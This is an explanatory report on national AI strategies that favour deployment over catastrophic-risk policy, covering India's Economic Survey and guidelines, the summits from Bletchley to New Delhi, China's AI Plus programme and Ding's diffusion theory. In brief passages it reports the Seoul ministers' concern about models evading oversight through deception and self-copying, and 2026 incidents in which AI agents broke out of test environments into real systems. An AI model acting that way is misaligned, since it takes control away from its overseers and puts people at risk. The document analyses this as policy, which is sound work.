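# Sector-by-sector AI deployment as a national priority, and its relation to catastrophic-risk policy

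## What governments are choosing between

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for how its country will develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence. *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (Kerry and Mishra, 2026) reports that almost every nation had one under way by early 2026. Many governments focus their plans on spreading AI through ordinary industries and public services. They treat the risk of a catastrophe caused by the most capable systems as a lesser concern, or as a matter for the few countries that build those systems.

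A deployment-first strategy is a national AI policy that directs its goals and funding mainly toward wider use of AI in the economy and public services, and gives catastrophic risk lower priority. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of critical systems, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. A catastrophic-risk agenda is a set of policies aimed at that risk, such as tests of the most capable models, safety rules for their developers, incident reporting, or limits and pauses on development.

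Singapore's "National AI Projects" are a typical deployment policy. Kerry and Mishra describe them as building AI into public services, education and infrastructure. A typical catastrophic-risk policy is for governments to test new models before their developers release them. Countries and companies agreed to such testing in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, 2026). Singapore was among the countries that then set up a public body for AI safety. So one government can hold policies of both kinds, and "deployment-first" describes which kind its strategy emphasizes.

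### What a strategy contains, and what "priority" can mean

Strategies usually combine targets, money, infrastructure, rules and institutions. India, for example, aims to have 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. It also funds 500 doctoral scholars, according to its government's Press Information Bureau. The European Union runs programmes that give researchers and firms access to computing power. It also has a binding law, the AI Act, and an AI Office to oversee it.

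Kerry and Mishra think most government plans copy a generic "stack" of computing power, chips, large models and regulation. They think governments would do better to pick two or three sectors in which the country is already strong, write performance tests for those sectors, and use public purchasing to bring AI into them. Private investors will not necessarily do this on their own. In their data for 2014 to 2025, AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received about 42% of private AI investment, medicine and health care 6.5%, and environmental technology 0.03%, though they say some of the small figures may reflect poor reporting.

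When a government calls something a priority it may mean any of four things, and they can come apart.

- Order in time. A government can deploy now and deal with danger later, or insist on testing before release. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the benefits first in a speech quoted in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026): "Once we honestly harness the benefits of AI", he said, countries must also find collective ways to reduce the risks.
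- Share of the budget. This is easy to measure and easy to misread. A team that tests models costs far less than a chain of data centres, so a small share for safety need not mean neglect.
- Legal force. A strategy can mention safety on every page and oblige nobody to do anything, while a short statute with fines attached changes what companies do.
- Diplomatic attention, meaning the subjects that ministers raise abroad and the texts they sign. Summit declarations are evidence of this and of little else.

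### The kinds of AI at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses a similar definition, describing highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The category changes as the technology advances, so a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary in 2026. The declaration also includes narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm, so a tool for a single field can fall within its definition.

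Sector-specific AI is built or adapted for one field, for example to give crop advice or screen X-rays. Some of these tools are small programs trained from scratch on one kind of image. Others are general models, possibly frontier ones, supplemented with local data and instructions. A farmer or radiographer may have no way of telling which kind they are using.

A small model needs little enough computing power to run on local hardware, and its makers have usually tuned it for a narrow set of tasks. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Many small models are open-weight, but so are some very large ones. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it if relations with the supplier go bad. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

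An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises government. The UK, the United States, Singapore and the EU all set one up after the Bletchley summit. The UK has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the US government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues read these changes as a shift towards national security and voluntary agreements with companies. But the institutes still test for cyber and biological threats, which are among the dangers the Bletchley governments singled out.

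### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Diplomatic attention shifted across four international summits between 2023 and 2026. The third column of the table gives Singh and colleagues' count of the references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration.

| Summit | Endorsers | References to "AI safety" | Content on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
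| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 14 | "Severe risks" from weapons assistance and from models that evade oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Emphasis moves to sustainability, human rights and inclusion |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | None |

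The governments at Bletchley, including China and the United States, agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The same declaration also addressed deployment. It opens with the uses of AI in health, education and food security, and its signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity.

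The word count barely changed at Seoul, but the content on danger became much more specific. The detail is in the ministers' statement, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces alongside the leaders' shorter declaration. Ministers recognised "severe risks" from models that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and from models able or inclined to escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. India signed the statement but China did not. The ministers also promised to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and saw no conflict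 between this and their commitments on risk.

At Seoul, sixteen companies separately promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The voluntary scheme has produced real but incomplete results.

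The Paris summit turned to other priorities. Its statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists goals such as bridging digital divides and speeding up progress towards the UN's development goals, and includes "safe" in a list of adjectives with "human-centric" and "ethical". The UK and the United States both declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the statement did not go far enough on national security. The American vice-president wanted more discussion of opportunity and warned that excessive regulation in Europe could hold innovation back.

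Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, as did China, Russia and every member of the G7. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing divergent approaches to AI, and securing endorsements from Iran and Israel, and from Russia and Ukraine, was something of a diplomatic achievement. But broad support was also to be expected, because the text commits its signatories to very little.

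Switzerland will host the fifth summit in June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the announcement by Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, pairs prosperity with "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". This brings back the word "safe" but does not commit to addressing any particular risk.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Each comes with at least one new platform or set of guidelines.

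1. Democratizing AI resources concerns affordable access to connectivity, computing power and other basic inputs. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI goes with it.
2. Economic growth and social good concerns wide adoption of AI across sectors. A Global AI Impact Commons is to collect successful uses so that other countries can copy them.
3. Secure and trusted AI comes with a Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice.
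4. Science has an international network of research institutions.
5. Access for social empowerment has a platform for exchanging knowledge about adoption.
6. Human capital covers skills and AI literacy, with principles for retraining workers and a workforce playbook.
7. Resilience, innovation and efficiency is mainly about the energy and natural resources that AI consumes. "Resilience" usually has a wider sense in AI policy, the capacity of a society to absorb and recover from harm.

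All seven pillars contain the word "voluntary", and the charter and the Trusted AI Commons are also "non-binding". The signatories mostly "take note of" the new initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that carries no promise to join or fund them. The words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. The closest it comes to the concerns of Bletchley is a remark in the third pillar that deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. Safety was more prominent in the preparations, where a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed a shared repository called the AI Safety Commons.

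Published counts of the endorsers differ, mostly because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 and 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which also makes 91 if the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, is included. The ministry's current list adds Colombia and has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, so they appear to have counted the two organisations twice.

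### The Frontier AI Impact Commitments

Companies made separate promises in New Delhi. Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* also lists Google, Microsoft and Cohere. Both commitments are voluntary. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can judge the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They will also improve the testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultural settings, working with governments and local groups on datasets and benchmarks. Each company can choose its own tools and methods of evaluation.

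Both commitments are useful to a government that wants AI to work in its clinics and schools. A model that performs well in English but badly in a patient's own language is a poor medical assistant, and usage data could show whether adoption is raising output. Neither commitment covers what a company should do when its own model becomes too dangerous to release, which was the subject of the Seoul promises. Those promises have not lapsed, so companies that signed both sets have two lists of commitments with almost nothing in common.

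Reactions to the outcome varied even among people worried about catastrophe. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered the existence of any commitments a good sign and hoped binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but that none of it had reached the official text.

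### Where the positions divide

Much of the disagreement between supporters of deployment and those who put catastrophic risk first comes down to four questions of fact.

How much harm a delay in deploying AI would do depends on how large the gains are in each sector and how soon they arrive. The New Delhi signatories wrote of "unprecedented potential". The $200 billion of investment announced around the summit shows what companies expect to spend, not what patients, farmers or pupils will gain. If the gains are large and early, any delay would do harm, above all to poor countries.

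Whether safety rules slow adoption may well depend on the rule, since a duty on a handful of frontier developers is a different burden from paperwork for every hospital that buys software. In Paris, the American vice-president warned against heavy regulation on the assumption that it slows adoption. The leaders at Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and on their view a government gives up little by pursuing all three.

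A country that uses only sector-specific AI, such as a crop-advice service on a small local model, could still be exposed to frontier risk. A cyberattack carried out with a frontier model could reach a country that has never trained or bought one. The governments that met at Bletchley held that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

It is unclear how much influence a country without frontier developers has over those risks. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised global oversight in his speech in New Delhi. A government that believes it cannot affect what frontier companies do has a reason to spend money on clinics and farms instead, even if it takes the danger seriously.

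## The case from scarce resources, as India makes it

India's finance ministry defends a deployment-first strategy mainly on grounds of cost. Its economists made the case in January 2026 in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, chapter 14 of the Economic Survey 2025-26, the ministry's annual review of the economy. The Survey's advice does not bind the government, which has followed only part of it on AI.

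### The argument

The argument is based on opportunity cost, the value of what a country gives up when it uses a resource for one thing instead of another. Building a frontier model takes capital, advanced chips, electricity and water, and India is short of all four. The economists conclude that India would achieve more by using these resources for many small models, each designed for a particular job in a particular sector.

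India's argument starts with the market for frontier models, almost all of which are trained by a few large firms. These firms' demand for hardware and power makes entry more expensive for everyone else. OpenAI, for example, signed a deal with two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory for 40% of the world's supply of memory chips. Export restrictions on the most advanced processors add a political obstacle. High-income countries have 73% of the world's data centres, while India has 3%.

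Water and electricity also limit AI deployment. An AI data centre can use up to two million litres of water a day, and India's groundwater is already under strain. Data centres can also destabilise a power grid. In July 2024, 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid at once, and the operators narrowly avoided a blackout. In India, new data centres would compete with homes and factories for electricity.

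Small models avoid much of this expense because they are cheaper to adapt and can run on a phone or an ordinary computer. A hospital or ministry can therefore process sensitive data on its own premises, and start-ups, universities and public agencies can all afford to build them. The economists propose a public platform called "AI-OS", with the state as a shareholder, modelled on Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and UPI, the instant-payment system. It would supply what these groups cannot easily provide for themselves: anonymised datasets from priority sectors, pooled data-centre capacity and a government-hosted repository for sharing code. Their examples of sector-specific AI already in use include thermal imaging for breast-cancer screening and landslide alerts in the Himalayas.

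This is a strong argument against building a frontier model in India but a weaker one for small models, because on cost alone a clinic might do better to rent access to a foreign frontier model and spend nothing on development. The economists object that relying heavily on foreign suppliers would leave India exposed to shifts in geopolitics. That worry is reasonable, but it is about independence, which costs money. The economists cite only one preprint, by Peter Belcak and colleagues, for the technical claim that small models are efficient and good enough.

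The strategy also relies on frontier spending by others. The economists expect know-how from frontier projects to reach India eventually, and they point out that the best open models are catching up with closed ones. Chinese companies often pay to train those open models. Sarvam AI, which has preferential access to government-backed chips, announced in 2026 that it would offer a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the government has backed a few chosen companies without building the industry around them.

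The government has not followed the advice on data centres either. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that the IndiaAI Mission, the main public funding programme, has secured more than 38,000 GPUs and is adding 20,000. It also shortlisted twelve teams to build foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. The Union Budget for 2026–27 gave data centres a long-term tax holiday within days of the Survey's warning about their cost. India is paying for sector-specific AI and for much of the infrastructure its economists hoped to do without.

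### The trade-offs

The economists organise their case around six choices, each with a danger on both sides.

| Choice | Dangers on each side | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models or applications | Prohibitive cost; or dependence on a few firms that set prices and standards | Systems for particular sectors |
| Scale or inclusion | Job losses faster than the economy can absorb; or firms stuck at low productivity | Control the pace of adoption |
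| Open or proprietary models | Uneven quality and fragmentation; or opaque systems and reliance on one vendor | Open models under a national strategy |
| Computing power or other uses of resources | Strain on power, water and finance; or too little capacity | Small models on local hardware |
| Regulation or innovation | Compliance costs that stifle small firms; or loss of trust and systemic risk | Obligations scaled to risk and size |
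| Autonomy or integration | Self-sufficiency that India cannot achieve; or exposure to export controls | Protect critical functions and stay open elsewhere |

The economists are willing to slow AI adoption to protect jobs. They propose an AI Economic Council that could sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether skills, data and laws are ready. So they accept in principle that a government may hold back a useful technology while its institutions adapt, but they apply this to unemployment and don't consider whether it should also apply to frontier models.

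Their own evidence on jobs comes from the United States, because its office workers are the furthest along in adopting AI. They estimated how employment in professional, business and information services moved with output, wages, prices and interest rates between March 2016 and July 2025, and allowed the relationship to change after December 2022, when generative AI tools became widely known. After that date, a given increase in output added fewer jobs in these services than before. In the rest of the private sector, they found no significant long-run change.

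The economists do not claim that AI caused the shift. Their comparison could not prove it, because the result would also reflect anything else that affected office work from late 2022 onwards, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology companies.

### The simulation of data-centre growth

To find out what would hold back a large build-out, the economists used an agent-based model, a simulation in which separate actors follow set rules and affect one another. The Survey's actors are data-centre operators in India who want to expand, and each needs finance, GPUs and a grid connection. The simulation runs for 40 quarters and counts how many operators are waiting for each.

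In the baseline scenario, demand for data-centre capacity grows by 24% a year, reaching about 8.6 times its starting level over the ten years. India accounts for 4% of world demand for GPUs. Operators borrow at 9%, electricity starts at 8 rupees per kilowatt-hour, and new power capacity takes three years to arrive. Finance is the first constraint, because operators have to build before they earn, but it eases as revenue comes in. GPUs then become the main constraint, with a growing queue that lasts for most of the simulation, while grid shortages occur intermittently.

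In the second scenario, foreign demand grows nearly twice as fast. GPUs become more expensive, lenders grow reluctant, and a lack of finance holds operators back for much longer. Even operators who eventually raise the money cannot be sure of getting hardware.

The third scenario tests whether easier financing would help. Demand in India grows by 32% a year, or about sixteenfold over the decade, and India's share of world GPU demand rises to 6%. Investors accept a 10% return instead of the 15% they wanted before, and banks have plenty to lend. Operators get financing two quarters sooner, but then spend much of the decade waiting for GPUs.

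The economists conclude from this that subsidies and cheap credit will not be enough, and that India needs several foreign sources of computing power and, eventually, more chips of its own. They say the result also supports small models on local hardware.

The paper describes the simulation as a stress test, not a forecast, and it should not be treated as more than that. The bottleneck results partly from the design, in which operators obtain GPUs by chance and after a minimum delay. None of the three scenarios increases the supply of GPUs, so the simulation cannot show how quickly the queue would clear if manufacturers expanded production. It also does not include small models, and it gives India a reason to prefer them only if they can do the work customers wanted the data centres for.

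### Whether frontier spending pays

The economists also consider frontier development a poor investment for the companies already doing it. The Survey calls the approach increasingly "unsustainable" and says early movers are locked into energy-intensive designs and growing financial commitments, with no clear route to revenue. India, it says, has "the benefit of hindsight" as a late mover.

The evidence for this dates from late 2025. It includes doubts from IBM's chief executive about the profitability of data centres, a projection that some firms would burn half a trillion dollars in cash by 2030, and a report that technology groups had moved $120 billion of data-centre debt off their balance sheets.

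All of these are facts or guesses about spending and debt, but the claim about unclear returns is also about revenue. A developer's sales can grow quickly while it still makes a loss, because it pays for the chips and training of its next model before that model earns anything. High sales would show that customers want frontier models, which would undercut the Survey's description of a technology without a clear source of revenue. But neither high sales nor a year of losses would show whether the investment will eventually recover its cost.

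India's case holds whether or not frontier models prove profitable. If they do, most of the profit will go to firms that already have chips, capital and customers, and an Indian newcomer would face the same shortages as before. But the claim that India gained by waiting would be weaker, and its dependence on the successful firms would become more expensive. If the spending collapses instead, the economists will have been right about the bubble, but the supply of better open-weight models, which their strategy needs, may also shrink.

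### Safety and the order of policy

The Economic Survey 2025-26 turns to risk near the end, in a passage that opens "Lastly, and most importantly". The passage takes up nine of the chapter's 101 numbered paragraphs, and its tone is more alarmed than the rest of the chapter would suggest. The Survey compares AI to nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, which need institutions to constrain them as well as to promote them. It points out that gene-editing kits are now cheap and easy to obtain, and that an advanced model could guide their use. In principle, it says, a motivated person with enough computing power and no formal training could engineer a pathogen.

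The economists do not trust developers to check their own work. They cite AI Lab Watch, an independent group that assesses companies' safety claims, for the finding that large developers hide the reasoning behind their evaluations and offer the public no evidence that their safeguards exist. The economists want publication of safety evaluations to be a "non-negotiable condition". They also want regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and joint evaluations with the British and American institutes. They would protect whistle-blowers too, an idea they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. The passage does not discuss lasting loss of human control over AI.

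The chapter then sets out a timetable that seems to contradict all this. The aim is to build "coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last". In the first phase, the government gets its new institutions working and encourages experiments. In the second, it introduces graduated legal obligations for AI firms, through existing sectoral regulators and not through a single AI law. The safety institute also moves from analysis to structured testing only in the second phase. Yet the chapter concludes that questions of safety "cannot be deferred" and that regulation must develop alongside deployment, "not in its aftermath".

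The best reply is that safety work starts in the early phases, before binding rules: officials learn to evaluate models, regulators collect evidence from real use, and existing law covers the harms that occur meanwhile. A government that cannot test a model cannot tell whether a developer has complied with a safety rule, and may write a bad rule that proves hard to repeal. Smaller Indian companies also gain time before they have to meet the fixed costs of compliance.

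This argument is persuasive for most sector-specific AI. If a crop-advice service gives bad advice, farmers complain, the developer corrects it, and the regulator learns something about what the rule should require. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because the first clear evidence of a problem might be the catastrophe itself.

The argument about compliance costs also does not apply to frontier developers. The economists themselves note that frontier companies and other cash-rich firms can often absorb these costs, and that the burden falls on small firms. A testing duty limited to frontier models would therefore cost Indian start-ups very little, and India could introduce it first. The chapter proposes something similar, heavier data obligations for large firms that train general-purpose models, but it does not revise the timetable to match.

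There is also no date or measurable trigger for moving from one phase to the next. The second phase begins once coordination is "functional" and early experiments have produced evidence, so a government that preferred to wait could always decide that neither condition had been met.

### The governance guidelines

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads on AI policy, had already published its own guidelines in November 2025. A government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), attributes India's achievements in AI to a "deployment-first philosophy". The third of the drafting committee's seven principles, or sutras, is "Innovation over Restraint".

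The text under that heading is milder than the heading. It gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all other things are equal, which makes the principle a tie-breaker. The principle doesn't apply when one option carries a serious chance of catastrophe, because other things are then not equal.

The committee believes existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime can deal with many of the risks, and it asks for a review to find the gaps. These laws are well suited to familiar harms such as fraud and the misuse of personal data. A duty to test frontier models before release would be a different sort of rule, and the guidelines do not propose one. They recommend voluntary risk-reduction frameworks, although they note elsewhere that voluntary frameworks lack legal force.

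The guidelines go further than the Economic Survey 2025-26 on loss of control over AI systems. They list it among the risks, together with cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, and recommend mandatory human oversight to guard against it in sensitive sectors. They are less demanding about openness than the Survey, which would make publishing safety evaluations non-negotiable. The guidelines instead suggest transparency reports, audits and self-certification.

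Both documents leave new laws for later. The guidelines' short-term tasks are to set up a governance group and an expert committee, devise an Indian system for classifying risks, and look for gaps in the law. In the medium term, the government would publish standards, open a national database of AI incidents, and amend existing laws where necessary. New laws for emerging risks would come in the long term.

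### India's response to the incidents of 2026

Officials were reconsidering that order within months. In July 2026 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said existing laws had been enough to deal with the first problems AI raised, but India might need dedicated legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

Over the same summer, AI agents at foreign developers broke out of their test environments and into real systems. In response, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access to them in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. The article has some authority as a comment on the guidelines because Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted them.

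On 21 September, the ministry answered calls for a global pause. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quotes unnamed ministry sources as saying, "We are not at the frontier end of it ..." The sources said India had aimed from the start for applications and models that work for its own people.

This is a sound answer to the question of a pause, because stopping Indian research on crop advice or speech recognition would not make an American or Chinese frontier model safer. But frontier models could still concern India, and the sources did not say otherwise. They classed incidents of this kind as cybersecurity incidents, which companies must already report, and said the ministry was tightening the reporting deadlines and the rules on what reports must contain.

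Outside government, commentators disagreed about how much further to go. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered wider adoption and its consequences the more pressing concern for a country behind the frontier. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, agreed that India should compete on usefulness, but wanted the country to measure AI's effects properly and manage its dependence on other countries. A Business Standard column, *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), treated frontier AI as a systemic risk to India's institutions and called for stronger evaluation and oversight.

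The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in mid-September that regulation was necessary, and on 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him calling safety "the most important point", though he focused on the danger of deepfakes. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks.

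Two weeks later he went further and said the risks had now crossed a threshold at which India should have a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The guidelines' action plan had listed new law as a long-term task.

By 6 December the consultation paper was about four weeks late, and the ministry gave developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). In September the ministry's sources had treated frontier models as a problem that arose elsewhere, but by December those models were delaying India's own rules.

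A fast-moving subject is a fair reason to rewrite a paper, but it may not be the only one. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that a government committee also owed a second working paper on AI and copyright by February 2026 and still had not prepared it in October. Slow rule-making is a particular problem for a policy that relies on adding binding obligations later.

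### The safety institute

The defence of the Survey's timetable depends on the early phases building real capacity to test models. India's safety institute is meant to do this, but official accounts differ on whether it exists. In a written reply quoted in The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*, the government said India "has established" it. In January 2026, the finance ministry's economists called it "proposed". The Press Information Bureau summary lists it among the new institutions the guidelines recommend, but also says it should have adequate resources, as though it were already operating.

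The most likely explanation is that India has a research programme that it calls an institute. The written reply lists projects on reducing bias, machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data) and watermarking AI-generated content. These are useful for everyday AI products, but none tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article published in Hindustan Times on 1 October, was still warning that if India waited, others would define what AI safety means for the developing world.

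The budget suggests a similar conclusion. The IndiaAI Mission has a five-year allocation of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion). According to a calculation on the personal website veda.ng, based on the ministry's February 2026 reply to parliament, the "Safe and Trusted AI" part receives about a fifth of the 1% set aside for overheads, or roughly 200 million rupees (0.2% of the total).

The sum is also small in absolute terms, though a small share alone need not mean neglect. Spread over five years, it is about 40 million rupees a year, enough to pay for a small research team but hardly for a programme of frontier testing. This figure is planned spending. The ministry's reply does not break down actual expenditure by purpose, and in 2024–25 the mission as a whole received only about an eighth of its revised budget.

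## The case from national power, in China and the United States

Supporters of wide AI deployment in China and the United States expect the country that uses AI most widely to have the stronger economy and, eventually, the stronger armed forces. Both countries have frontier developers, so these supporters base their case on national power, while India's economists base theirs on what their country cannot afford.

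### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the fullest version of this argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he tries to explain why one great power overtakes another during an industrial revolution. He argues that the winner is the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology, one that most sectors can use and that changes how they work. A common explanation is instead that the rising power invents first, dominates a few new industries and collects the profits until others catch up. Ding thinks a few industries are too small, and their advantage too brief, to explain the shift in power.

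A general-purpose technology takes decades to do much for productivity, because each industry must first redesign its machines, routines and products around it. Factories, for example, gained most from electric motors after their owners rearranged the buildings to suit them. Meanwhile, rivals learn how the invention works, so a head start in inventing it wears off. An advantage in adoption lasts longer and adds to growth in many industries at once.

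Adoption depends on people who can fit the technology to a particular job. Ding therefore puts less weight on star scientists than on large numbers of competent engineers and the institutions that train and connect them, such as engineering schools, technical standards bodies and university-company partnerships. He calls this "skill infrastructure". A country that has it adopts the technology faster, grows faster for longer, and can convert the extra wealth into military strength.

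His historical cases are the three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain iron machinery across many trades. In the second, in the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries and training many mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan did not overtake the United States. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises the case, Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States was better at bringing computers into the wider workforce because it had far more software engineers and computer scientists.

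Three cases are too few to separate the effect of skills from the other differences between these countries. The United States also had a huge home market, and Japan's slowdown followed the collapse of its property and share prices. Ding adds a statistical study of how computing spread between countries, which helps to show that engineering skills speed up adoption, but not that adoption decides which power becomes dominant.

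Ding judged the United States better placed than China to build the skills needed for AI. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises his finding that China does much worse at diffusion than people usually assume. He reached this view before China adopted its current programme, which targets that weakness.

Ding's theory supports spending on workforce training and AI adoption, but it gives no reason to neglect catastrophic risk. If a few months' lead in frontier models adds little to national power, a government gives up little power by delaying a release for safety tests. Anyone who cites the theory to justify deployment therefore has a weaker case for rushing frontier development.

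That conclusion assumes that a lead in invention fades, and frontier AI could make that assumption false. According to *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research and development as possible to their own models over the next two years. If this works, a small lead could grow, because the leader's models would build the next generation sooner. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could also do some of the adapting that Ding assigns to engineers. This would help a country with few engineers, as long as it had access to the agents.

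Physical limits would remain in either case. Even with a better model, someone still has to refit the steel mill or run the clinical trial. So Ding's theory will probably hold for longer in heavy industry and medicine than in software or cyber operations, where a model can do more of the work itself.

### China's AI Plus programme

China calls its programme for spreading AI "AI Plus". The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The document is a set of "opinions", which set goals for ministries and provinces and leave the detail to later documents. It covers six fields.

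| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, open datasets, faster conversion of research into products |
| Industry | AI in design, testing and production; farm robots and drones; AI in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | AI assistants and companions, connected cars, home robots, wearable devices |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for elderly people, retraining for workers |
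| Governance | City management, government paperwork, disaster warning, policing and control of online information |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, rules made through the United Nations |

The scope is much wider than that of a typical sector strategy. Governance includes uses that strengthen the state's surveillance powers, and global cooperation is closer to foreign policy than to a sector.

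The programme aims for China to lead in integrating AI with the six fields by 2027, and for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by then. By 2030, the rate is meant to pass 90% and AI to be a major source of economic growth. By 2035, the country is meant to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

The percentages refer to devices and agents, not to companies that use AI, and the State Council did not define what they are percentages of. The devices it mentions elsewhere include connected vehicles, AI-enabled phones and computers, and smart home equipment. If owning one of these is enough to count, ordinary phone upgrades could meet much of the target without any factory changing how it works. Reaching 70% within about two years would be extraordinary if the rate instead measured the share of firms that rely on agents for their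 main business.

China is pursuing wide adoption and frontier development together. The State Council wants new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters as well as applications, whereas India's economists would choose applications over frontier models. At a briefing on 31 July 2026, the planning agency's spokesman Jiang Yi praised the trillion-parameter open models that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a report by the Chinese financial outlet 证券时报.

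### How the programme reaches factories and power stations

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, and the ministries write plans for their own sectors. Eight government bodies produced the plan for manufacturing, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), named after the industry ministry that led the work. Its goals for 2027 are:

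- deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing, plus specialised models for every industrial sector
- 1,000 high-quality industrial agents
- 100 good industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI that other firms can adopt
- 1,000 model companies, and two or three firms powerful enough to shape the whole market.

An appendix turns this into instructions for each industry. Steelmakers, for instance, should use AI to monitor equipment, adjust furnace settings, forecast product quality and trace defects. The ministries want small models for niche industrial jobs as well as large ones, so this part of the Chinese programme has something in common with India's.

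These instructions come with public support. Local governments may give firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" to cut the cost of developing and using AI. A national AI investment fund backs projects and is meant to attract other investors. The State Council also asks for "patient capital" (money that can wait years for a return) and rules for sharing the losses when an investment fails.

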